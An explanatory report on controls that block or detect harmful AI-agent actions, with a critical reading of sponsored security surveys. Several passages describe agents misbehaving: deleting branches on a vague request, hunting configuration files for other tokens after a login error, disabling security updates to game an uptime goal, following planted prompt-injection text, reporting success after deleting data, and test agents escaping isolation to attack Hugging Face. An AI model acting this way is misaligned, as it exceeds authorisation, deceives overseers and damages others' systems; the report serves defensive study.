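# Stopping harmful actions by AI agents before they happen, or detecting them afterwards: how organisations do each

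## What is the difference between stopping an AI agent's action and finding it afterwards?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, and decides those steps itself. Companies and public bodies use agents to write and deploy code, answer customers, change account records and manage staff permissions. Some of the agents' actions do harm, such as deleting files that people need, sending data to the wrong recipient or switching off a safeguard. An organisation can stop a harmful action with a *pre-action check*, which is a decision to allow, refuse, change or hold an action after the agent has proposed it and before it takes effect. Or it can find the action from records or consequences once it has taken effect, which is *after-the-fact detection*, and then try to limit or reverse the damage.

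The language model in an agent only produces text. A program around it, the *harness*, calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. A *tool call* is the agent's structured request to run an operation, such as deleting a file or sending an email, with details such as which file or which address. The harness passes the request to the tool and returns the result to the model as more text, which the model uses to produce its next request. Many harnesses reach outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool call's *effect* is the change it makes in a real system. Every request and result goes through the harness, so it is also a natural place to watch what an agent does, as Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* points out.

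Ordinary software also deletes files and sends emails, but an AI agent can be given only an aim and work out the steps itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" among the things that set agents apart.

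### The path of one action

Suppose a company's engineering manager tells an agent to tidy up the firm's code repositories, the shared stores that hold each program's source code and its history. The agent makes a call to list the repositories, and the harness returns forty names with the date each one's main version last changed. One main version has not changed for fourteen months, so the model produces a call to delete that repository. The harness sends the call to the hosting service with the agent's credentials, and the service checks that the credentials allow deletion and deletes the repository. The agent goes on to the next name and finishes with a summary that reports no problems. Nine days later, a colleague in finance tries to run the yearly billing program, which was stored in that repository, and finds it gone. Two engineers had also kept unfinished work there, on side branches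 that did not affect the date the agent saw.

Real cases come close to this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the checks in the company's coding agent, mentions an internal incident in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work within a shared repository). In an example Anthropic adapted from the same incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote ones, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command.

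A pre-action check runs after the model requests the deletion and before the deletion happens. It can use the manager's words, the operation, its target and the earlier calls. Possibly nobody involved knows whether finance still needs the repository, so the check has to rely on a forecast, which can be enough. Anthropic's grounds for blocking the branch deletion are that the request was vague, that the deletion was irreversible and that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, none of which requires knowing what the branches contained. A fixed rule, a second model or a person can make the decision. If a person makes it, the check is called an *approval gate*. The two possible errors are a *false block*, where the check refuses or holds a harmless action, and a *missed harm*, where it allows a harmful one.

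The systems an agent connects to can check its actions too, as well as the harness. In the example, the hosting service checked the agent's credentials and would have refused the call if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber recommends setting such limits in the connected systems, because an agent that cannot delete production data will not do so, whatever its instructions.

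*Containment* means halting an agent or removing its access so that it can do no further harm. It comes too late for the billing repository, which takes only a moment to delete, but it may still save the other thirty-nine. Someone who notices the first loss while the agent is still working can act without knowing how far the damage has gone. They should remove the agent's access. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes the point that a convincing instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. Once the company revokes the agent's credentials, the hosting service refuses its next call, whatever text the model produces.

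After-the-fact detection starts from a known effect rather than a forecast. The repository is gone and finance needed it, so the company now has to find out who or what deleted it, on whose instruction, and what else was deleted. To do that it needs an *audit trail*, a record from which people can reconstruct an agent's actions and the instruction behind them. The agent's own summary is not enough. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may report at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Cragg warns that an agent sometimes deletes data or bypasses a control and then reports that the task went fine. He wants organisations to log every action at the system level, in a store that the agent cannot alter.

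An agent's action can erase the record needed to detect it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious insider who asks a software-updating agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does, deleting part of the evidence. Even if the record survives, a person or a program has to examine it to detect the action. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs" of its agents' recent break-ins at other organisations and still did not catch them.

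*Rollback*, which returns a system to its state before the action, comes last on the path but depends on preparation made beforehand. The company can recover the code if it has a backup or if the hosting service keeps deleted repositories for a while. Rollback can't undo the delay to the bills, or take back an email that a customer has already read.

A preventive check must decide quickly on each action it covers, with incomplete knowledge, and some of its errors block harmless work. Detecting a harmful action afterwards allows more time to establish the facts, but by then someone has already borne the harm. An organisation may well have one without the other, such as records but no means of halting an agent. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts, logging and mechanisms to interrupt an agent as separate measures.

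### Three causes of the same deletion

The billing repository could have disappeared because the agent made a mistake, followed hostile instructions in something it read, or pursued its task beyond what the manager had authorised.

In the story above, the model mistook a quiet repository for an abandoned one. Anthropic describes such errors as misunderstanding the "blast radius", the range of things an action affects. For instance, an agent might treat a shared resource as a test copy, or somebody else's branch as its own. Vague requests can lead to such errors. When a user told an agent "cancel my job", the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

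Hostile instructions in material that an agent reads are called *prompt injection*. An attacker can plant them in a file, a web page or an email. In the company's case, an attacker might add a sentence to a text file in one of the other repositories, claiming that maintenance requires deleting the billing repository. The harness gives the model that file as text, just as it did the manager's request, and language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, as Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* explains. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

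An agent can also understand the aim correctly and take a step towards it that nobody allowed. Suppose the hosting service had refused the deletion, and the agent had then searched the company's configuration files until it found an administrator's key. Anthropic's log contains a very similar case, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens when it could have asked for permission. The Australian guidance describes a related pattern, *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. Its example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts.

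A far larger case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running internal cyber-security tests when its agents escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Homeland Security Newswire cites an investigation by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as research systems with reduced safeguards, so the episode is poor evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. It does show that agents can work around a control that keeps them from finishing a task.

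Anthropic added a fourth possibility, a model that pursues its own goal, but wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time.

The agent may make the same tool call, such as deleting a repository, in all of these cases. The cause matters less when checking the action beforehand than when repairing the damage. Anthropic's response to every cause on its list is to block the action, and its check compares the call with what the user asked for, without reading the agent's explanations. Afterwards, the repair depends on the cause. After a mistake, the company has to restore what was deleted and give a clearer instruction. After an injection, it has to find the planted text and every other agent that read it, and after the misuse of an administrator's key, it has to replace the key. If the audit trail contains only the deletion, and not what the agent read and tried beforehand, people have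 to guess the cause.

### The choice before there were agents

People working on computer security faced this choice half a century ago. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the defences of the time were mostly designed to keep outsiders off the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that these defences did nothing to stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The panel hoped to solve this with a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson's example of such a list, taken from Graham and Denning, is a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

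Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. He then compared a commercial system of the time with these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf with that check suspended. If the operating system counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

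Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar demand in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of *complete mediation*, the system must check every access to every object for authority. They were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. Their principle of *least privilege* holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident. Their glossary also includes an early form of the approval gate called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed.

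Saltzer and Schroeder also considered *compromise recording*, which means using a mechanism that reliably records a breach instead of a more elaborate one that prevents it. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily but will damage the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will notice. This can be enough when knowing about the loss allows a remedy, as when an army that knows its plan has leaked draws up another. Computer systems rarely relied on it, they wrote, because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach. A breach usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and erase the records of it.

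### What agents change

An AI agent makes both stopping and detecting harmful actions harder, partly because it works with valid credentials. A reference monitor checks whether a given user may perform a given operation on a given object. It allows the company's agent to delete the repository because somebody gave the agent's account that right, but the permissions don't record whether the manager wanted this repository deleted. The audit logs don't show this either. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. Because every step runs under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and detection comes late.

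Speed is the second difficulty. An engineer who deletes repositories by hand needs time for each one, and may stop to ask a colleague about one of them. A harness can send the next call as soon as the last result arrives, at any hour, which leaves less time for containment to save anything. According to Korman, the risk rises most when someone gives an agent a long task with a difficult goal and walks away. Requiring a person to approve each step slows the agent to a human pace, but there is commercial pressure against that. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August most plans for Anthropic's coding agent would start new sessions in auto mode, which leaves approvals to automated checks.

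Conventional software follows a path that a programmer wrote and a tester can try in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences that turn minor errors into major ones. Each call can be acceptable on its own. For example, an agent may be allowed to read the customer list, write files to a shared folder and give a contractor access to that folder. A check that considers one call at a time allows all three, even though together they leak the list. Some systems don't check every call and instead evaluate an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. According to the Australian guidance, an attacker can then exploit a stale "allow" decision.

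All these controls depend on someone knowing that the agent exists. A *shadow agent* is one that runs in an organisation without the IT or security staff knowing about it. They have set up no check to stop its actions and don't know which records to read, so they will probably learn of it the way finance learned about the billing program.

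## How many organisations can stop a harmful action before it executes?

About one organisation in ten says that it can stop an agent's risky action before it executes, and another quarter say that they can stop some. The figures come from Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,253 cyber-security and IT professionals early that year. Netskope, which sells security software for AI tools and agents, supported it. Respondents had to say whether their organisation can "prevent a risky AI-driven action" before it executes, with an agent's deletion of a code repository as the example. They chose between four answers:

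- 9% said yes, they have "inline prevention" for agents' actions and for calls to an API, the interface through which one program uses another. An inline control sits in the path of a request and decides on it before passing it on.
- 24% said partially, since they can prevent some actions but not all.
- 35% said no, they would see the action only in the logs afterwards.
- 32% said no, they have no visibility into agents' actions.

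When asked how their organisations mainly enforce AI security policies, 31% of respondents, the largest group, said they rely on employees to follow written rules. Another 23% said they block violations in real time at a gateway or proxy, a server that the traffic passes through. A further 20% scan for violations afterwards and repair them, 15% use controls on the device itself, and 11% have no policies or don't enforce them.

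More organisations block violations in real time (23%) than can prevent an agent's risky action (9%) because the enforcement question covered all use of AI, including employees typing into chatbots. The real-time controls that respondents reported most often block file uploads (48%) and detect pasted text (37%). A company can stop an employee from uploading a contract to a chatbot but have no controls on its agent's access to its repositories. The enforcement question also allowed only one main method, so a company that relies mostly on written rules but requires a person to approve deletions would count among the 31%.

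A third figure in the same report comes from a question about maturity, in which 7% of organisations chose the answer "We have proactive governance". Cybersecurity Insiders state that only 7% govern AI with real-time enforcement, which seems to concern the same ability, but the answer those organisations chose doesn't mention real time.

### What the 91% includes

The report's best-known figure is that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. That figure counts everyone except the 9% who answered yes, but only 35% of respondents said they discover actions afterwards. Another 24% can prevent some actions, and the 32% with no visibility may never discover them at all.

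The report also describes the 91% inconsistently. On one page these organisations "can't reliably stop" actions before execution, which fits the answers well enough. On the next page they "cannot stop an agent before it acts", which is wrong for the 24% who can prevent some actions. Adding the two "no" answers gives a better figure, with 67% of organisations saying they cannot prevent a risky action and 33% saying they can prevent at least some.

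Being able to prevent only some actions may be sensible. Cybersecurity Insiders advises companies to require human approval before an agent creates an account, changes permissions or transfers data outside the organisation. A company that followed this advice and let its agents do everything else unchecked would have to answer "partially", and the headline would include it among those that find out too late.

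The results are also hard to interpret because respondents answered the prevention question even if their organisation ran no agents. Agents were in limited production at 24% of organisations and in production at scale at 9%. Another 23% reported shadow usage, 34% kept agents to experiments or a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and 10% prohibited them. The prevention question had no option for organisations without agents, so those that prohibited them had to pick one of the four answers.

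The report nevertheless concludes that fewer than one in ten organisations "running agentic AI" can stop an agent from deleting a repository. That would follow only if organisations with agents gave much the same answers as those without, and the report doesn't give separate figures for the two groups. If all of the 9% with inline prevention belong to the 33% with agents in approved production, then 27% of those organisations (9 out of 33) could stop the deletion. If the 24% who can prevent some actions belong there too, every organisation with approved production agents could stop at least some actions. This is surely too optimistic, but the published totals don't rule it out. They also don't rule out that the organisations with inline prevention have used it only on experiments.

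Permissions further complicate the example of the deleted repository. Only 25% of respondents said their AI tools or agents have write access to code repositories, and 29% said their AI tools have read-only access everywhere. Limiting an agent's permissions, as Cragg recommended, also prevents the deletion, but the "yes" answer mentioned only inline prevention, so a respondent whose agents can only read might reasonably have chosen any of the four answers. Respondents could also report access only for the tools they know of, and a shadow agent may be running with an employee's own permissions.

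### The margin of error

Cybersecurity Insiders give a margin of error of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence for their survey of 1,253 people. It comes from the standard formula 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest, at 2.8 points, when p is 50%. For an answer that 9% of people gave, it is about 1.6 points.

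The formula assumes a random sample, in which every organisation in the population has a known chance of selection. It measures only the error caused by chance in that selection. The report mentions "a stratified sampling approach", which means dividing the population into groups, such as industries or company sizes, and sampling from each. This helps if selection within each group is random. The report doesn't explain how respondents were found or how many people declined.

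Suppose that 20% of organisations can prevent a risky action, but that people at the other 80% worry more about agents and are two and a half times as likely to answer a survey about them. The survey will then find that about 9% can, even with ten thousand respondents, because a larger sample reduces the margin of error but not the bias from who chooses to answer.

It is also unclear which population the percentages describe. A third of the respondents work at organisations with more than 10,000 employees and only 5% at organisations with fewer than 500, so the results are weak evidence about small firms. The report refers to "organizations" throughout, but several respondents could work for the same company. About two thirds of respondents work in information security or general IT, and some may not know which checks their organisation's software developers have switched on in their coding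 agents.

Netskope has an interest in a low figure because the report ends by recommending the kind of inline enforcement that Netskope sells, though this doesn't make the answers false. Any influence the sponsor had is easier to suspect in the choice of headline than in the data. The report prints all four answers, so readers can add them up differently.

### Surveys that asked related questions

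Other surveys, also funded by companies that sell agent security, have measured parts of the same ability. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for Token Security, which paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of organisations require a person to approve the action, 24% log it and 11% block it automatically. The published summary doesn't account for the remaining 27%.

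The 11% who block automatically and the 9% with inline prevention are close, but the figures don't necessarily confirm each other, because an approval gate also stops an action if it holds the call until someone decides. Blocking and approval together come to 49%, well above the 33% in the Netskope-supported survey who can prevent all or some risky actions. Part of the difference may come from the word "requires", since a company may have a rule that a person must approve such actions but no mechanism that holds the call in the meantime. An agent that exceeds its scope is already breaking the rules, so a rule alone can't be relied on to stop it.

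A similar doubt applies to another result from the January survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review higher-risk actions. A further 24% keep a person involved in most tasks. About three quarters therefore claim some human review, which is hard to reconcile with 67% being unable to prevent a risky action, unless much of that review happens after the action, as the word "review" allows.

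PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* describes the 24% as companies that "just log" the action, but the original finding is only that they require logging. Their log entries could also trigger an alert to someone who responds within minutes.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security. Their organisations had at least 1,000 employees and were "deploying or evaluating" agents, so some had no agents at work yet. TechInformed reports that 34% evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action, 38% rely on periodic policy reviews, and 21% rely on standing permissions, which the agent keeps until someone changes them.

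The 34% is puzzling if taken literally, since connected systems normally check an agent's credentials on every call. The respondents probably had in mind a fresh decision about whether the agent should take a particular action at that moment. Even that decision may cover only the agent's permissions, so the 34% could include companies whose checks would not have prevented the loss of the billing repository.

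In the same survey, 94% of enterprises trust that their agents don't have too much access and 33% enforce it, according to the headline of Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. The gap is real, though somewhat narrower than the headline suggests. The 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident as well as those who were "very" confident, while the 33% counts only organisations that apply least privilege to new agents from the start. A company outside the 33% can still be honestly confident, since it may start an agent with broad access and cut it back at a later review. But in the 38% of organisations that give broad access and review it periodically, an agent can use whatever it was given until the next review.

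Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain in October 2026. It found that "on average, only 51% of agents have policy enforced on what they can do". This is a share of agents, not the share of organisations that enforce a policy. With two companies, the average would be 50% if one covered all of its agents and the other none, or if both covered half. The figure also doesn't distinguish between types of policy, such as a limit on which databases an agent may read and a ban on deletions.

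| Survey | Sponsor | Date | Respondents | Published wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Netskope | Early 2026 | 1,253 cyber-security and IT professionals | Can "prevent a risky AI-driven action" before it executes | 9% yes, 24% partially, 35% only see it in logs, 32% no visibility |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | "When agents exceed their scope" | 11% block automatically, 38% require approval, 24% require logging |
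| EMA, in Cequence Security's release | Cequence Security | Published by September 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders, organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Evaluate authorisation "at the moment it attempts a specific action" | 34% |
| EMA, same survey | Cequence Security | Same | Same | "Provision agents with least-privilege access" | 33% |
| Gravitee | Gravitee | October 2026 | 900 senior technology leaders, US and UK | Agents that "have policy enforced on what they can do" | 51% of agents, on average |

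The EMA survey is by far the smallest. Even if its sample were random, the margin of error on the 34% would be about 6.5 percentage points either way, so a change of a few points in a later edition would not show that the true share had changed.

### Why reported incident rates run from 47% to 98%

If few organisations can stop harmful actions, many should have suffered some. The companies that sponsor these surveys often lead with an incident rate, but the published rates differ too much to all be measures of the same thing.

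Surveys that ask the same people several questions give the clearest evidence that wording matters, because the sample stays constant. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) surveyed 445 IT and security professionals for the security company Zenity. Of these, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said agents never do so. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone outside the 8%.

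EMA's results also vary with the severity of the event. It found that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access at 65% of organisations. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 29% of organisations had a measurable impact, and the rest of the 65% caught a near-miss before it did material harm. A near-miss may even count as successful prevention if a check caught the action in time. Cybersecurity Insiders likewise report that AI caused operational issues at 37% of organisations, but 29% called the issue a "minor nuisance" and 8% a significant disruption. That survey question covered any "AI tool", although the report's text attributes the issues to agents.

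Some surveys also count suspicions. The security company Salt Security asked more than 380 professionals whether an agent had taken an action in the past 12 months that their organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) reports that 49.8% confirmed or suspected this. The accompanying headline doesn't mention suspicion and reports that half of organisations "have had an AI do something they did not authorize". An unexpected action may also be harmless or even useful. Of the respondents who answered yes, 41.9% said that the action modified or deleted data. That is about 21% of the whole sample, and of all these rates it is the closest to measuring the kind of harm in the billing example. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* adds that 86% of the organisations surveyed use at least one agent, so roughly one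 in seven had little chance of an incident unless it had a shadow agent.

Gravitee's surveys show how much a rate can change from one edition to the next. An earlier survey found that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to agents in the last twelve months, according to CIO Dive (2026). OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* puts the number of respondents at 919 executives and practitioners, but leaves out the word "suspected". In March, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) was already reporting rates above 80% in every major industry. By October the rate was 52%, but this covered only senior technology leaders, and the published result did not mention suspected incidents.

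Agents probably did not become safer between April and October. Over that period, Gravitee found that the share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16%, while the share of agents that organisations monitor and secure barely changed, from 56% to 57%. With more agents and much the same controls, there is no obvious reason for incidents to fall by a third or more. The change in who answered and what they counted is a better explanation. Gravitee's November release doesn't claim an improvement.

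In the Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys, by contrast, the incident rate was higher in the later one. It was 47% in the survey for Zenity, from September and November 2025, and 65% in the one for Token Security, from January 2026. Even if the samples were random, chance alone could not explain an 18-point increase with samples of this size. But the earlier figure covers a "security incident", while the later one covers agent-related incidents in general, with operational disruption among the consequences, so we can't tell from these figures whether incidents became more common that winter.

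The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. In the past year, 95% of those companies had at least one insider incident that they linked to an AI agent or another autonomous system, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). That figure depends largely on how companies define insider risk. An insider incident is normally one that an employee or other trusted person causes, by accident or on purpose, but 78% of the respondents now include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Of the 600 companies, 587 had at least one insider incident of some kind. On average, AI and autonomous systems accounted for 28% of these incidents and people for the other 72%. Help Net Security points out that the 95% figure doesn't measure how many incidents were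 serious.

Two surveys use even more alarming terms. The software company AvePoint surveyed 750 IT leaders and found that 88.4% of organisations had had an agent-related "security breach", according to Enterprise DNA. Gravitee's nearly identical figure comes from a different survey. Economist Enterprise (2026), with support from the security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 people and reported that 98% of organisations had already experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". This is the highest rate of all, even though counting only "disruptive" incidents would normally lower it. The published sentence gives no time limit, whereas most of the other surveys cover twelve months, and it does not specify how much disruption counts.

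| Rate | What it counted | Respondents | Sponsor | Named source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | "Security incident involving an AI agent", past year | 445 IT and security professionals, autumn 2025 | Zenity | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 49.8% | Confirmed or suspected action not intended, expected or authorised, past 12 months | More than 380 security and technology professionals, 2026 | Salt Security | Salt Security |
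| 52% | "Agent-related security or privacy incident", past year | 900 senior technology leaders, October 2026 | Gravitee | Gravitee |
| 65% | At least one agent-related incident, past year | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Token Security | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 65% | Agent acted outside intended scope or authorised access, near-misses included | 202 IT and security leaders, 2026 | Cequence Security | TechInformed |
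| 88% | "Experienced or suspected" security or data privacy incident, last 12 months | 919 executives and practitioners | Gravitee | CIO Dive |
| 88.4% | "AI agent-related security breach", past 12 months | 750 IT leaders, 2026 | AvePoint | Enterprise DNA |
| 95% | Agent or other autonomous system linked to an insider incident, past 12 months | 600 chief information security officers, 2026 | Trellix | Help Net Security |
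| 98% | "Disruptive agent-related incident", no period given | More than 800, 2026 | Rubrik | Economist Enterprise |

All of these rates count organisations with at least one incident, so they depend on how many agents each organisation has, and better wording wouldn't fix that. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with ten agents then has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 150 has a 78% chance, even though the agents are equally safe. A survey of large companies will therefore find a higher rate than a survey of small ones, and the rate will rise as companies add agents. Finding out whether agents are becoming more dangerous would require the number of incidents per agent or per thousand actions, which none of these surveys publishes.

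### What the surveys agree on

In two surveys with different sponsors, samples and questions, only 9% and 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically stops anything an agent shouldn't do. The share rises to about a third under looser descriptions of control, such as checking authorisation at the moment of action. It is close to a half if the count includes every organisation that says it requires a person's approval.

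Confidence also exceeds enforcement across the surveys, as in EMA's 94% and 33%. The earlier Gravitee survey found that 82% of executives believed their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions. In AvePoint's survey, 82.7% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised AI access to data. SecurityBrief Asia reports that 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had nevertheless experienced such an incident in the past year.

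Osterman Research, which runs surveys of this kind itself, calls the gap between the deployment of agents and the security around them "a recurring finding across most of the research we see" in *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026). This agreement between surveys would be stronger evidence if their sponsors had different interests. Nearly all the sponsors sell products for closing the gap, and a survey that found no gap would do little to market those products.

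On the other hand, the respondents have a reason to overstate their ability to stop harmful actions. Most of them are responsible for security or IT, so answering "we would only see it in the logs" means admitting a weakness in their own work. Their "no" answers are therefore fairly believable, but the "yes" answers are less certain because nobody tested whether their systems would stop a harmful tool call. The 9% is the share of respondents who believe their inline prevention works, and the share whose prevention would stop a real deletion could well be smaller.

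About one organisation in ten probably has automatic prevention that it considers general, and between a third and a half can probably stop or hold at least some actions. These estimates apply mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, and to the agents they know about. The last limit matters because 82% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey had discovered previously unknown agents within the past year.

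## How much of what their agents do can security teams see?

Most organisations say they can see what their AI agents do, but only about one in eight can trace every agent's actions from the original instruction to the outcome. Full visibility means knowing which agents exist, what they can access, what they did, and on whose instruction. An organisation may know some of these things well and others poorly. For example, it may keep a full list of its agents but no record of their actions. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys that security companies paid for, so it has the same weaknesses as the incident rates.

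### Which agents exist

In the January survey for Token Security, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, but 82% had recently discovered unknown ones. At least half of all respondents (68 + 82 − 100 = 50%) must therefore have reported high confidence despite recently discovering unknown agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) adds that 41% had made such discoveries several times.

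This is less of a contradiction than the Alliance thinks. A team that has just found a shadow agent and added it to its list has some reason to feel better informed, and the 18% who found none may include teams that never looked. The title also overstates the finding slightly, because an agent is no longer unknown once someone has discovered it. The 41% is stronger evidence of a problem, since it suggests that shadow agents keep appearing after an organisation starts finding them.

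Shadow agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms where employees build their own assistants (47%). Developer-created workflows and online business software with built-in automation followed at 40% each. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) points out that anyone can now start an agent. In most of these places, an employee can probably do so without a purchase request that would alert the IT department.

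Few organisations keep a list that would show new agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026), which reports on an autumn 2025 survey of 285 IT and security professionals, found that only 21% of organisations maintained a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. The identity-software company Strata Identity commissioned the survey. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 43% of organisations use four or more agent platforms and only 5% use a single one, so a company usually can't get a full list from one supplier's administration page.

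A company without a registry can look for agents in its network traffic. According to Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), 27% of organisations use tools that discover unauthorised AI in real time, 31% rely on reviewing logs afterwards, and 21% cannot detect it at all. Only 12% can reliably tell an employee's personal account from a company account on the same AI application, so an agent running from a personal account may look like approved use. In the same survey, 23% reported shadow use of agents, much lower than Token Security's 82%, but respondents could choose only one description of their organisation's adoption, so a company with approved agents in production and two unapproved ones would probably have chosen "production".

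Lists also go out of date when people stop using agents. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organisations have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they fully retire them. An abandoned agent may still hold working credentials months later, when nobody remembers who owned it.

### What the agents can reach

An organisation that knows an agent exists also needs to know which systems and data the agent's credentials give it access to. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reports that 52% of companies can track and audit all the data their agents use or share. The figure comes from a survey by the identity-security company SailPoint, which covered 353 IT professionals, according to TechRadar's *Love and hate*. Knowledge of agents' access to data also varies within a company, at 71% for IT teams, 47%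 for compliance teams, 39% for legal staff and 34% for executives. Surveys of executives and administrators could therefore give quite different pictures of the same firm.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Of these, 74% said agents often receive more access than they need, and 79% believed agents create new access routes that are hard to monitor. At 52% of organisations, agents at least sometimes inherit access originally granted to a person or another system.

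When an agent inherits a person's access, it is hard to judge from the agent's job what it can reach. For example, an agent that tidies up repositories using the engineering manager's credentials can open whatever she can, which may include salary records and her team's accounts. An inventory might still list it as a repository tool. In the Token Security survey, 59% of organisations documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed their permissions. Comparing an agent's purpose with its permissions would reveal its access to the salary records, but only if the agent is in the inventory.

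### What the agents did

Far fewer respondents report visibility when asked about individual actions. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, apparently by the security company Illumio, whose vice-president of industry strategy comments on the results. In the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

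Salt Security asked survey respondents how long they would need to determine every action a specific agent took the previous day. 15.7% said they could do it in minutes, and 64.5% said they would need hours or days of manual work. The published summary doesn't account for the remaining fifth, some of whom may not be able to do it at all. In the same survey, one in eight (12.5%) said they could consistently trace an agent's full path, from the instruction through tools and programming interfaces to the outcome, across all their agents.

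Gravitee also reported a figure of one in eight, but for the ability to fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago. In government and the public sector, the figure was 8.8%. Salt Security's question about the full path mainly tests whether the records cover every agent and every step, while Gravitee's also tests whether they survive for a month. The finance department in the billing example noticed its loss after nine days, by which time short-lived records would have gone.

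Cybersecurity Insiders asked about the use of AI in general, including employees' use of chatbots:

- 6% claimed complete visibility, meaning that they see all AI activity, including prompts, uploads, calls to programming interfaces and MCP communications.
- 45% see the AI applications they manage but have blind spots for shadow AI.
- 35% see only network traffic, which means the internet domains that people and programs contact, without the content.
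- 14% have no meaningful visibility.

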